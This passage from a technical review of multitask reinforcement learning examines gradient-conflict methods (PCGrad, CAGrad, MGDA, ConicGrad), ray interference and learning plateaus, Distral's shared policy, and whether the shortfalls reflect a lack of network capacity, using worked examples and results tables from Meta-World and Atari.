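1. Compute a separate gradient for each task.
2. For task i, go through the other tasks in random order and take the inner product of gᵢ with each gⱼ.
3. If the inner product is negative, replace gᵢ with gᵢ − (gᵢ · gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖²) gⱼ. This removes the part of gᵢ that points against gⱼ. Otherwise leave gᵢ unchanged.
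4. Do the same for every task, add up the altered gradients and give the result to the usual optimiser.

Each comparison uses the other task's original gradient. Yu and colleagues apply the procedure to both the actor and the critic in an actor-critic agent.

Take g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), whose inner product is −1. The plain sum is (0, 1). PCGrad changes g₁ to (1, 0) + ½(−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5) and g₂ to (−1, 1) + (1, 0) = (0, 1), so its sum is (0.5, 1.5). The inner product of each task's original gradient with the update gives that task's first-order gain, leaving out the step size:

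| Update | Length | Gain on task 1 | Gain on task 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| PCGrad (0.5, 1.5) | 1.58 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| PCGrad, shortened to length 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

PCGrad's step is 58% longer than the plain sum of the gradients, which is why it appears to help task 1 without hurting task 2. At equal length, PCGrad improves task 1 by 0.32 more than the plain sum does and task 2 by 0.37 less, so the total improves slightly less. To first order, this always happens, because the plain sum is the direction in which the total rises fastest. At equal length, PCGrad therefore only shifts progress from one task to another, except where curvature makes the first-order prediction wrong and the total can improve.

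To check whether the longer step explains their results, Yu and colleagues tested one version with PCGrad's direction and the plain gradient sum's length, and another with the plain sum's direction and PCGrad's length. Both did worse than full PCGrad, but changing only the length did much worse than changing only the direction, so the new direction mattered in their set-up.

A change of direction can still be a correction of scale. For two conflicting tasks, PCGrad's sum can also be written as

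(1 − g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₁‖²) g₁ + (1 − g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

In the example, this is 2g₁ + 1.5g₂. PCGrad therefore raises both tasks' weights, and it raises the weight of the task with the shorter gradient more. If g₂ is ten times as long as g₁ and the angle is 120 degrees, the weights are 6 and 1.05, so the two contributions differ in length by a factor of 1.75 instead of 10. Kurin and colleagues prove that PCGrad also amounts to reweighting when there are more than two tasks, with weights that are partly random because the order of the tasks is random.

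### MGDA, CAGrad and ConicGrad

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) uses the shortest weighted average of the task gradients as its update. In the example above, this is (0.2, 0.4), which gives both tasks a gain of 0.2. For a step of fixed length, this direction makes the smallest gain across tasks as large as possible. MGDA stops at any Pareto-stationary point, including one where performance on a task is still poor, so the result can depend heavily on the network's starting weights.

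CAGrad keeps the update close to the average gradient, g₀. As Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, define it, the update d solves

maximise the smallest gᵢ · d, subject to ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c‖g₀‖

The constant c sets how far the update may move from the average gradient. At c = 0, CAGrad is ordinary training on the average loss, and as c grows, it approaches MGDA. Liu and colleagues prove that, with smooth losses and small enough steps, CAGrad with any c below 1 converges to a point where the gradient of the average loss is zero. PCGrad has no such guarantee, because it also stops wherever two tasks' gradients are exactly opposite.

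With every update shortened or lengthened to 1, the four methods divide the gains in the example as follows:

| Method | Gain on task 1 | Gain on task 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| PCGrad | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| MGDA | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

Hassanpour, Janjua and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone*, propose ConicGrad, which limits the angle between the update and the average gradient rather than the distance between them. With c = 0.5, ConicGrad allows an angle of up to 60 degrees, while CAGrad's limit on distance allows at most 30. ConicGrad then gives the update the same length as the average gradient, so longer steps can't explain any advantage.

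### The first Meta-World results

Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad on MT10 and MT50 with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience. The agent collected the same amount of data from each task and trained on 128 stored samples per task at every step. The actor and critic were six-layer networks with 160 units per layer for MT10 and 300 for MT50.

PCGrad solved all ten tasks in MT10 and about 70% of those in MT50. Plain joint training solved fewer than half in each, with or without a separate output for each task. Separate single-task agents eventually did as well as PCGrad, so plain joint training showed strong negative transfer. The single-task agents needed about 2 million more samples than PCGrad on MT10 and 15 million more on MT50.

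Forcing the gradients of different tasks to be perpendicular, so that they neither helped nor hurt one another, performed much worse than PCGrad on MT10. PCGrad leaves positive inner products between gradients unchanged, so the comparison suggests that tasks benefit from them.

Liu and colleagues later published success rates averaged over 10 runs:

| Method | MT10 | MT50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain joint SAC | 49% | 36% |
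| Joint SAC with a separate output per task | 61% | 45% |
| PCGrad | 72% | 50% |
| CAGrad | 83% | 52% |
| One SAC agent per task | 90% | 74% |

On MT10, CAGrad closed 83% of the gap between plain joint training and the single-task agents. On MT50 it closed only 42%, and even the best multitask method tested, which also used written descriptions of the tasks, had a success rate of just 54%. PCGrad's 72% success rate on MT10 is well below the complete success that Yu and colleagues reported, so the experimental set-up must matter a great deal.

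### Ordinary training catches up

Kurin and colleagues argue that the plain baseline had been weak because of how researchers trained it. They used SAC on Meta-World again and made three changes that have nothing to do with conflicts:

- They stored more past experience.
- They added a penalty on large weights in the actor, a common form of regularisation.
- They stored raw rewards and normalised them only when drawing a training batch.

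The third change fixes a problem in an earlier set-up, which normalised each reward with a running average before storing it. Because the average changed during training, two nearly identical events could be stored with very different rewards. The results were also sensitive to how fast the average changed. Kurin and colleagues believe the baseline of Yu and colleagues scored even lower because it did not normalise rewards.

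After these changes, no special optimiser significantly outperformed the plain sum on MT10 or MT50. The tests included PCGrad and MGDA but not CAGrad. PCGrad's average on MT50 was slightly higher than the plain sum's, so it may have a small real advantage. However, computing 50 separate gradients raised the training time on MT50 from about 15 hours to more than a week.

Xin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for language and vision tasks. In their large-scale experiments, the special optimisers did no better than ordinary training on a weighted average of the losses. Xin and colleagues tuned those weights, whereas Kurin and colleagues gave every task a weight of 1. Since PCGrad amounts to changing the task weights at every step, well-chosen fixed weights could plausibly achieve much the same result.

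Kurin and colleagues suggest that the special optimisers act mainly as regularisers, which keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. Their best evidence comes from CelebA, a supervised problem with 40 yes-or-no questions about photographs of faces. Plain training without regularisation quickly pushed the training losses towards their minimum, so conflicts weren't preventing the network from learning the tasks. The network then overfitted. The special optimisers delayed this, but stopping plain training early matched their results.

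This explanation fits reinforcement learning less well. Yu and colleagues also found that PCGrad worked like a regulariser on an image dataset, where the training losses fell about as fast with it as without it. On Meta-World, though, it greatly improved performance on the training tasks, which reducing overfitting wouldn't obviously do. Kurin and colleagues' other explanation, that PCGrad reduces differences in the scale of returns, seems more likely here. They expect PopArt to have a similar effect without needing a separate gradient for each task.

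### ConicGrad and the single-task baseline

Hassanpour and colleagues report that ConicGrad reaches a success rate of 89% on MT10, with a standard error of 2 points. They list single-task agents at 90% and plain joint training at 49%. Taken at face value, these results mean that one network can learn ten tasks almost as well as ten separate agents, and that nearly all of plain joint training's 41-point shortfall was avoidable.

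But the figures for plain training, the single-task agents, PCGrad and CAGrad match those in the 2021 table by Liu and colleagues, so Hassanpour and colleagues apparently did not rerun them. Kurin and colleagues had already improved on this kind of baseline, here 49%, with ordinary methods. ConicGrad's lead over it therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from handling conflicts rather than from other differences in training.

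Their table also shows how unreliable such comparisons can be. NashMTL, which treats choosing an update as a bargaining problem between tasks, scored 91% in its original paper but only 80% when another group repeated the experiment. That gap is larger than ConicGrad's 6-point lead over CAGrad.

### Conflict in the actor and the critic

*Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (Joshi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides newer baselines from a very different training regime. Its benchmark, MTBench, runs thousands of simulations at once on a single graphics processor. It includes the 50 Meta-World tasks, rebuilt with a different robot arm and retuned rewards, and 20 obstacle courses for a four-legged robot. Most tests use PPO, an actor-critic algorithm that learns from fresh experience instead of stored data. On Meta-World, each method is run 10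 times for a billion frames per run.

Joshi and colleagues measured the cosine between the gradients of every pair of tasks, separately for the actor and the critic. The lowest cosines were lower in the critic than in the actor, where the team reports no similar conflict. They conclude that predicting returns is the main bottleneck in multitask training. One reason may be that the tasks have different reward distributions, which produce critic gradients of different sizes.

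They say that resolving conflicts consistently improves performance, but the results are more mixed. These are the success rates on MT50:

| Method | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 63.3% | 60.9–65.4% |
| PCGrad | 59.7% | 55.5–64.1% |
| CAGrad | 67.7% | 64.8–70.5% |
| FAMO | 74.5% | 73.3–75.8% |
| Separate output per task | 74.0% | 71.5–76.6% |
| No critic | 74.5% | 73.3–75.6% |

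PCGrad did no better than the plain sum, and CAGrad gained about 4 points. FAMO gained 11, although it only adjusts each task's weight during training and doesn't compare gradient directions or need to compute the tasks' gradients separately. This suggests that balance between tasks mattered more than the angles between their gradients.

On MT10, none of the three methods clearly beat the plain sum. CAGrad did worse, with an interval of 79.2–86.3% against 87.0–88.0% for the plain sum. On the obstacle courses, PCGrad beat the plain sum by at most 1.5 points.

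The 11-point gain from removing the critic supports the idea that the critic is a problem. Without a critic, the actor trains on the actual returns at the end of each episode, so errors in predicted returns can't affect it. But removing the critic also eliminates prediction errors that would occur with a single task, so the gain is an upper limit on the benefit of removing conflict in the critic, unless the noisier actual returns hurt performance. To separate these effects, we would need single-task agents trained with and without a critic.

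Conflict in the critic is also weak evidence of how the network chooses actions. A critic must predict different returns for tasks with different rewards, even when the same movement is right in all of them. The critic isn't used once training is over. So gradients can conflict in the critic even if the policy uses one general mechanism for every task.

A lack of conflict in the actor doesn't show that such a mechanism exists either. If each task used separate weights, the tasks' gradients would have inner products of zero and so wouldn't conflict. Clearly positive inner products would be better evidence of sharing, but the tasks might share only vision or movement, as may also be true of the positive transfer on DMLab-30.

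### Why the results differ

PCGrad helped a lot in Yu and colleagues' 2020 experiments but little in Kurin and colleagues' 2022 experiments, even though both groups used SAC on the same suite. Reward normalisation probably explains much of this difference. Without it, a few tasks can dominate the plain sum, and PCGrad partly compensates by giving more weight to tasks with short gradients. Normalising the rewards leaves less imbalance for PCGrad to correct. The larger replay buffer and the penalty on the actor's weights could also have helped, because they stabilise training without making the gradients any less opposed.

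The choice of algorithm may matter too. SAC trains its actor to choose actions that the critic predicts will have high returns, so an error in the critic directly affects the actor's update. Joshi and colleagues used PPO with very large batches, which reduce the noise in each gradient. Their plain baseline scored about 87% on MT10, which left little room for improvement, and most of the gains appeared on MT50.

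The papers also measure success differently. Kurin and colleagues report the best average success rate at any point in training, while Joshi and colleagues average over the last five rounds of training. An optimiser that mainly prevents late collapses would look better on the second measure. The papers may also have used different versions of Meta-World's reward functions.

The evidence that opposing gradient directions cause much of the negative transfer on these tasks is therefore weak. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Yu and colleagues changed the direction of the update but not its length. However, a new direction can also rebalance the tasks. A better test would first equalise the lengths of the task gradients, then compare PCGrad with the plain sum at the same step length. It would also include single-task agents trained with the same settings.

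## Interference through the agent's own experience: plateaus and Distral

A reinforcement learning agent collects its own training data, so it learns almost nothing from a task on which it never earns a reward. In joint training, a small early lead on one task can therefore delay learning on the others for a long time. Learning the first task changes the shared weights and lowers performance on the other tasks, so the agent earns even fewer of the rewards it needs to learn them.

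### Ray interference

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, named this problem after the fish, which their diagram of it slightly resembles. They argue that it requires two conditions:

- The tasks' gradients conflict.
- Learning depends on performance, so the agent learns slowly about whatever it currently does badly.

Agents that learn only from actions their current policy has just chosen, known as on-policy agents, are likely to meet the second condition.

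The smallest example has two tasks and no sequence of steps. The agent sees a red or a green light and presses one of two buttons. Button 1 pays 1 point when the light is red, button 2 pays 1 point when it is green, and a wrong press pays nothing. The agent has one weight for red, θ₁, one for green, θ₂, and a shared weight, θ₃, which is a general preference for button 1. Its chances of pressing the right button are

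J₁ = σ(θ₁ + θ₃) for red

J₂ = σ(θ₂ − θ₃) for green

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ). Since a correct press pays 1, these chances are also the average returns. Their gradients are

∇J₁ = J₁(1 − J₁) × (1, 0, 1)

∇J₂ = J₂(1 − J₂) × (0, 1, −1)

The cosine between the two tasks' gradients is −½ whatever the weights are, because the tasks pull θ₃ in opposite directions. The factor J(1 − J) makes learning slow both when the agent is nearly always right, because little remains to learn, and when it is nearly always wrong, because it rarely earns the reward.

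Write a₁ for J₁(1 − J₁) and a₂ for J₂(1 − J₂). If the agent follows the sum of the two gradients in very small steps, the returns change at these rates:

rate of J₁ = a₁(2a₁ − a₂)

rate of J₂ = a₂(2a₂ − a₁)

Suppose the agent starts out right 5% of the time on red and 15% on green. Then a₁ is 0.0475 and a₂ is 0.1275, so J₁ changes at a rate of −0.0015 and J₂ at +0.026. The agent gets worse at the task it was already worse at. Solving the equations numerically gives roughly the following path, where time is the number of updates multiplied by the step size:

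| Time | Right on red | Right on green |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 15% |
| 18 | 0.9% | 95% |
| 53 | 0.7% | 98.7% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 99% |
| 170 | 5% | 99% |
| 200 | 95% | 95% |

The agent masters green quickly, then spends most of its training getting its performance on red back to the starting level. If it had started at 10% on both tasks, it would have reached 95% on both at about time 38. If it had started at 5% and 15% but with no shared weight, it would have reached 95% on red at about time 50.

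At time 100 the agent shows severe negative transfer on red, and by time 200 it shows almost none. Both tasks give the same reward, and the three weights can represent the right answer to both, so neither reward scale nor capacity explains the delay. The conflict is temporary, but it causes a long delay because the agent has to recover from such a low level.

### Saddle points and plateaus

The delay happens near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but performance is at neither a maximum nor a minimum. In the example, one saddle point is where the agent is always right on green and never right on red. The agent can't improve on green, and it gets no rewards on red to learn from. Another saddle point has the colours swapped. The learning path approaches a saddle point from one direction and leaves in another, moving very slowly in between. On the path above, total performance improves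 about 200 times more slowly at the slowest point than at the start.

Many starting points lead to such a plateau. When both returns are close to zero, each falls whenever the other is more than twice as large. Schaul and colleagues call the regions where this happens winner-take-all regions. If starting points near zero are spread evenly over all angles in the plane of the two returns, about 59% of them lie in one of these regions. Some paths that start outside them also reach a plateau. In simulations where the two returns added up to 0.2 at the start, half of the runs hit a plateau flat enough to make learning about ten times slower than necessary.

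Supervised learning removes the plateaus, but the tasks still conflict. If the agent is told the right button each time, the factor J(1 − J) becomes 1 − J, which is largest when the agent is always wrong. The cosine is still −½, but from the same start of 5% and 15%, J₁ now rises at a rate of 0.050 and J₂ at 0.096. Learning stops only at the solution to both tasks.

With more tasks, the agent can pass through a series of plateaus. In runs with eight lights and eight buttons, it typically learned roughly three tasks before the first plateau and the rest one at a time, with plateaus that grew exponentially longer. Schaul and colleagues suggest two reasons. The last tasks have suffered interference for longest, so they start from the lowest level of performance. Also, any step that helps a new task may harm the ones already learned, and further training on those tasks then reverses it, so only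 changes that don't affect any of the old tasks last.

### Remedies tested and untested

Schaul and colleagues tested several ways to break one of the two conditions in the light-and-button setting. Using separate networks, or separate weights for each light, removes the interference. Choosing buttons at random while learning, or training on the right answers, removes the dependence on performance. Each of these changes eliminated ray interference, but making the network deeper or wider did not substantially change the dynamics.

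They discuss a much longer list of remedies that they did not test. To reduce interference, designers could give each task its own output, use methods that act on conflicting gradients, or put losses on a common scale as PopArt does. To weaken the link between performance and data, they could add exploratory experience, replay neglected experience more often, or reward partial progress. They could also train separate networks and combine them by distillation. A curriculum that favours tasks with recent progress could make the problem worse, because it gives more practice to the task that already dominates learning.

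It is unclear how often ray interference occurs in large agents. Schaul and colleagues note that multitask IMPALA shows no visible plateaus, and they offer several possible explanations, including positive transfer that outweighs the interference. Population-based training could also hide plateaus, because a stuck agent can copy a luckier one. They recommend looking at individual runs, since averaging learning curves smooths plateaus away. They then suggest checking whether the plateaus disappear with separate networks or a fixed set of data.

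### Evidence from larger agents

One game can contain several tasks, so the same problem might appear without explicit multitask training. *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020) tests this by having a fresh agent take over from where a trained agent reached its highest score. In 5 million frames, the fresh agent raised the median score as much as the original agent did in another 200 million. This suggests that learning the early part of a game makes the later part harder to learn. But the result is better evidence of interference than of the full cycle, because these agents learn off-policy from stored experience.

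Language models trained by reinforcement have the same dependence on performance. GRPO, the algorithm that compares several answers to each question, gets no signal from a question if every answer is wrong. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that, when the rewards are free of errors, the speed of learning on a question is proportional to

[p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

where p is the chance of a wrong answer. By this formula, the model learns about 127 times more slowly on a question it gets right 1% of the time than on one it gets right half the time.

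Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, looked for ray interference in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a language model with 4 billion parameters. They collected 256 hard mathematics problems on which the model had failed in all of 128 attempts, and mixed in problems that it solved about 30% of the time. They also tried adding a hint to copies of the hard problems, namely the opening of a correct solution. These are the success rates on the hard problems with one attempt each:

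| Training problems | No hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 13.6% | 15.5% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 14.3% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 14.0% |

The easy problems greatly reduced progress on the hard ones. Hints that let the model earn some reward on the hard problems restored most of that progress. Ray interference predicts both results. However, the easy problems may also have taken up practice that would otherwise have gone to the hard ones, which would lower the score without any conflict.

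A smaller experiment with one hard and one easy problem gives more direct evidence of interference. An unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one considerably, while a closely related problem of similar difficulty did much less harm. (The text of Qu and colleagues even reports a slight speed-up with the related problem, but the caption of their graph reports a slowdown.)

Average performance can also rise while interference makes a model worse at some problems. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters using GRPO. On the Minerva test, its success rate with one attempt rose from 16.8% to 24.0%, but the share of problems it could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell from 70.7% to 65.1%. They then trained only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong, and added a penalty for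 forgetting its earlier behaviour. With these changes, the model scored 23.1% with one attempt and 68.8% with 256. Because they made both changes together, we can't tell how much of the difference came from leaving out the easy problems.

Easy tasks can also help a model learn harder ones. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, trained another 1.5-billion-parameter model to multiply. It got nothing right in 1,000 updates when trained only on five-digit numbers. When trained on a mixture of three to nine digits, it learned the lengths in order, each soon after the one before. When the mixture had large gaps between the lengths, accuracy on the harder problems plateaued for a long time.

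Multiplying short and long numbers uses the same skill, so practice on one can make the first success on the other more likely. An agent can therefore learn tasks one after another without interference. Testing for interference requires checking whether performance on the later task falls while the agent learns the earlier one, and whether the agent would have learned the later task faster if trained on it alone.

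### Distral's shared policy

Two years before Schaul and colleagues described ray interference, Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017) proposed Distral (short for "distill and transfer learning"), a method that deals with part of the problem. They blamed poor multitask results on unequal reward scales and on gradients from other tasks, which can act as noise. Distral gives each task its own policy and connects these policies through a shared one.

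Call the policy for task i πᵢ and the shared policy π₀. Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over the behaviour of each task policy and added up over the tasks:

Σₜ γᵗ [ Rᵢ − c_KL log(πᵢ / π₀) − c_Ent log πᵢ ]

Each policy here stands for the probability it gives to the action that the agent took at step t. The expression has three parts:

- Rᵢ is the ordinary reward on the task.
- The c_KL term penalises a task policy for moving away from the shared one. On average, the logarithm gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If a task policy chooses an action with probability 0.9 and the shared policy gives it 0.3, the penalty for that action is c_KL × log 3, or about 1.1 c_KL.
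- The c_Ent term rewards entropy, which is high when a policy spreads its choices over many actions.

The penalty also trains the shared policy. With the task policies fixed, the best π₀ is the one that assigns the highest probability to their actions, which makes it their average, or centroid. If three task policies turn left with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in a situation that occurs equally often in all three tasks, the shared policy turns left with probability 0.6. This is distillation, but it happens during training and the result feeds back into the task policies. An action that works in several tasks becomes more likely under π₀, which reduces the penalty for trying it in the others.

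Distral averages the networks' behaviour rather than their weights. Two networks can behave identically with very different weights, so averaging their weights might produce a network that behaves like neither.

In the simplest version, each task policy is a complete network and π₀ is another. Teh and colleagues also tried a two-column form, in which a shared network gives each action a score h and a small adjustment comes from a second network for the task, with its own score fᵢ. The task policy is then

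πᵢ(a|s) ∝ exp(α h(a|s) + β fᵢ(a|s))

where α = c_KL / (c_KL + c_Ent) and β = 1 / (c_KL + c_Ent). The shared policy uses h alone. Anything that the shared column learns is immediately available to every task, so transfer can be faster. But rewards from every task now change the shared column directly, which brings back some risk of interference.

### Why an easy task makes entropy matter

The penalty for leaving the shared policy can do harm when the agent solves an easy task before finding any reward in the others. The shared policy moves towards the easy task's solution, and the penalty pulls the other task policies along because they have no rewards pulling them elsewhere. If that solution is nearly deterministic, the agent may never find the rewards in the harder tasks.

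For a fixed shared policy, the best task policy has the form

πᵢ(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s)^α exp(β Qᵢ(a,s))

where Qᵢ estimates the future return after an action, including the penalties. Say the shared policy chooses left 99% of the time and right 1% of the time, and the agent has learned nothing yet that distinguishes the two actions in a harder task. Without the entropy term, α is 1 and the task policy simply copies the 99% and 1%. With α at ½, the value that Teh and colleagues used, it takes the square roots of the two probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 91% and 9%. If the agent has to turn right twice in a row to reach its first reward, its chance of doing so rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 120.

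The entropy term makes exploration more likely but can't guarantee that it finds anything. Random exploration is much more likely to find two turns in a corridor than a long correct proof. In the language model of Qu and colleagues, an entropy bonus combined with a KL penalty did not make more of the hard problems solvable, and the model's choice of words became increasingly random.

### The two-room grid world

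The first test uses two rooms joined by a corridor. Each task puts the goal in a different place, and the agent starts each attempt from a random position. It loses 0.1 points per step and 0.5 for hitting a wall, and gains 1 for reaching the goal. Teh and colleagues used only the KL term and compared Distral with agents that learned each task separately. Distral learned faster and more steadily and reached better policies.

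The shared policy learned what the tasks had in common, which in the corridor was to keep the agent moving in its current direction. Some goals lie to the left and others to the right, so a policy that received only the agent's position would have to average the two and wander back and forth. Distral's policy also receives the previous action, so it can carry the agent through the corridor whichever room the goal is in. A new task then needs much less exploration.

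### Mazes, navigation and laser tag

Teh and colleagues then used the 3D world from which DMLab-30 also draws its tasks. They tested four versions of Distral, with one or two columns and with or without the entropy term, against three baselines trained with A3C:

- A separate network for each task.
- One network for all the tasks.
- The two-column network without the KL penalty.

The last baseline has the same structure as two-column Distral, so a difference in their results can't come from extra weights. Each method had 36 runs, four for each of nine combinations of settings, with the same amount of experience per task.

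The eight maze tasks had fixed layouts and similar aims. All four versions of Distral learned faster than the three baselines and scored higher at the end, and the two-column versions learned fastest. Without the entropy term, Distral learned faster at first but ended with lower scores, probably because it stopped exploring too early. The single shared network and the two-column baseline did well in some runs, but in others they failed, or learned and then got worse. Teh and colleagues attribute this to interference between tasks, though they did not measure the gradients.

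On four navigation tasks, with new maps in every episode, Distral again finished higher and varied less between runs. The two-column versions did best.

The eight laser-tag tasks differed more from one another, and Distral had no clear advantage over separate networks on them, though it still clearly beat the single shared network. The one-column versions did better than the two-column ones, especially early in training, perhaps because they could learn features for each task separately. The versions without the entropy term again levelled off early.

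The two-column version with both the KL and entropy terms was the most robust. In the mazes, it had good final scores in more of the 36 runs than any other method. Robustness matters in practice because a method that works only with carefully chosen settings takes many training runs to tune.

The evidence is mainly learning curves, averaged over four runs with the best settings for each method, and plots of the final scores from all 36 runs. The score plots make the claim about robustness fairly convincing, but four runs per setting are too few to establish small differences in final score. The experiments also don't test the entropy argument directly, since none varies whether the agent solves an easy task first.

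### What the designers built in

Distral avoids much of the interference by giving each task weights that the other tasks can't change. Each task policy still collects its own experience, so its behaviour still determines the data it learns from, but the shared policy and the entropy term can help it find a first reward. Distral's success is good evidence that sharing all the weights between tasks was part of the problem.

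Distral is much weaker evidence about what a single network would learn, because Teh and colleagues chose a common default policy and a separate policy for each task before training began. Its resemblance to a federation of skills with some shared habits therefore comes from the design. Training determined only what each policy learned. In the grid world, the default policy learned a habit that helps with many goals, while the task policies determined where to go.

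A single policy given the goal's location as an input could learn to find a route to any location. That would be closer to a single general skill, at least within these two rooms. Distral's grid-world agent had no such input, so the experiment couldn't show whether training would have produced that solution.

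## Whether tasks run out of network capacity

Distral's separate task policies also give it more weights than a single network has. A single network might do worse than the single-task experts because it is too small. This is hard to test because a larger network can also reduce other training problems.

### What the claim says

Let Jᵢ(θ) be the score on task i when the network has weights θ, and let Eᵢ be the score of the single-task expert. The network lacks capacity for a set of tasks if

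for every θ, some task i has Jᵢ(θ) < Eᵢ − ε

where ε is a shortfall too small to matter. The claim covers every possible setting of the weights, including settings that training would never reach. One setting that works for all the tasks is therefore enough to refute it, while any number of failed training runs can't prove it.

Two other problems can produce the same low scores:

- Training misses a good setting that exists. In the example with the red and green lights, three weights were enough for both tasks, but the agent still spent most of its training near a plateau.
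- The network loses plasticity, which is its ability to keep learning. After long training, its weights can reach a state where new experience hardly changes its behaviour, even though a fresh network of the same size could still learn from that experience.

### A conflict that no size cures

Some conflicts come from missing information rather than missing weights. Suppose an agent moves a lever to a position a, which should be −1 in task A and +1 in task B. The reward is minus the squared distance from the right position. If the agent's observation is the same in both tasks, it has to choose the same a in both. When the tasks are equally common, the average reward is

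−½(a + 1)² − ½(a − 1)² = −(a² + 1)

The best compromise is a = 0, which is wrong in both tasks and earns −1 in each. A network with a billion weights can't do better, because it gets the same input in both tasks and so gives the same output.

Giving the agent a task identifier z, which is −1 in task A and +1 in task B, removes a conflict that would otherwise be permanent. A network with a single weight w and the output a = wz solves both tasks with the same rule at w = 1. The reward is −(w − 1)² in both tasks, so the two gradients are identical.

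Memory can replace the identifier if the agent sees its rewards. In an episode of ten steps, it could first try a = 0.1, which earns −1.21 in task A and −0.81 in task B. The agent can then tell which task it is in and choose the right position for the other nine steps. Its total reward averages about −1 across the two tasks, compared with −10 for the compromise.

Missing information about which task the agent is doing probably explains little of the negative transfer in the main experiments. Agents can tell Atari games apart by how they look, and agents on Meta-World receive a task identifier. The Meta-World agents need it because the same numbers in an observation can mean different things in different tasks, as Joshi and colleagues point out. In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) added a task identifier to an agent learning eight Atari games. The agent learned the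 simpler games faster at first, but the identifier brought little lasting benefit on the complex ones.

### Testing capacity by distillation

The most direct way to refute the capacity claim is to find weights that let one network perform all the tasks. *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) did this for a few Atari games. Its experts, or teachers, were DQN agents. A DQN outputs a Q-value for each action, which estimates the future return after that action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value.

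Each teacher played its game while the system recorded the screens and the Q-values. A new network, the student, then learned to match the teacher's preferences without using any rewards. To express these preferences as probabilities, Rusu and colleagues used

p(a) = exp(q(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(q(b)/τ)

with τ = 0.01. The small τ exaggerates differences between actions. If two actions have Q-values of 5.00 and 5.02, then τ = 1 gives them probabilities of 49.5% and 50.5%, and a tiny error in the student could reverse the choice. With τ = 0.01 they get 12% and 88%. In Breakout, a student that copied the raw Q-values reached 34% of its teacher's score, while one that copied the sharpened probabilities reached 95%.

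For Freeway, Pong and Q*bert, Rusu and colleagues compared one distilled student with a network of the same design that learned all three games by joint DQN training. Each had 1.88 million weights, only 11% more than one teacher. The games shared about 90% of the weights, and each had its own small output module. These are the scores as percentages of the teachers' scores:

| Game | Joint DQN | One student for three games | One student per game |
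|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 90% | 102% | 104% |
| Pong | 74% | 104% | 101% |
| Q*bert | 87% | 150% | 155% |
| Geometric mean | 84% | 117% | 117% |

The same network that reached only 84% with joint training can therefore play all three games at least as well as the teachers, so lack of capacity can't explain the shortfall. A student that learned only Q*bert scored just as high in that game as the three-game student, so the high score isn't due to positive transfer from the other games. On average, the three-game student did at least as well as three separate students.

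Distillation removes several problems at once. The probabilities have the same scale in every game, so games with larger scores don't dominate training. The teachers collect the data, so a student that plays badly still sees good play. The targets also stay fixed, whereas in DQN training they depend on the network's own changing predictions. The experiment therefore rules out a lack of capacity as the cause, but doesn't show which of these other problems mattered.

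The result for ten games was less clear. The student had 6.76 million weights, four times as many as one teacher but only 40% of the ten teachers' total. It averaged 89% of the teachers' scores, with 155% in Seaquest but only 55% in Beam Rider and 32% in Space Invaders. Even so, distillation worked far better than joint DQN training, which in preliminary runs did no better than chance on most of the ten games.

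The ten-game student may look as though it ran out of room, but Rusu and colleagues also distilled each game separately into smaller networks:

| Networks | Weights in total | Mean score | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten students with 428,000 weights each | 4.3 million | 108% | 79% |
| Ten students with 113,000 weights each | 1.1 million | 102% | 49% |
| Ten students with 62,000 weights each | 0.6 million | 84% | 21% |
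| One student for all ten games | 6.8 million | 89% | 32% |

Ten single-game students with 113,000 weights each matched the teachers on average, and together they had fewer weights than a single teacher. The ten-game student had six times as many weights as those ten combined and did worse, so the total number of weights wasn't the limit. The network's layout might have been, because its first layer had 64 filters, while ten small students with 16 each would need 160 side by side.

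Rusu and colleagues also note that smaller networks score considerably lower when trained with DQN, although a distilled network with a fifteenth of the weights can match a full-sized DQN. They suggest that DQN needs the extra capacity because its network has to represent a series of policies before it reaches the last one. They also think a larger network may learn faster from rare high returns. So a smaller network that does worse at reinforcement learning may still be large enough to represent the solution.

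These experiments cover only ten games, and the teachers played some of them, including Ms. Pac-Man, below human level. A network that had to play all 57 games at the level of the best later agents might well need more weights.

### Testing capacity by scaling

The other test is to enlarge the network. Researchers had designed several special architectures for Meta-World, many of which have more weights than the plain networks they replaced. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, tested whether the designs or the extra weights deserved the credit. These are the success rates in their own runs:

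| Architecture | How it combines tasks | MT10 | MT50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | A routing network mixes modules differently for each task | 71.4% (older rewards) | not given |
| PaCo | Each task's weights are a mixture of common sets of weights | 73.6% | 58.9% |
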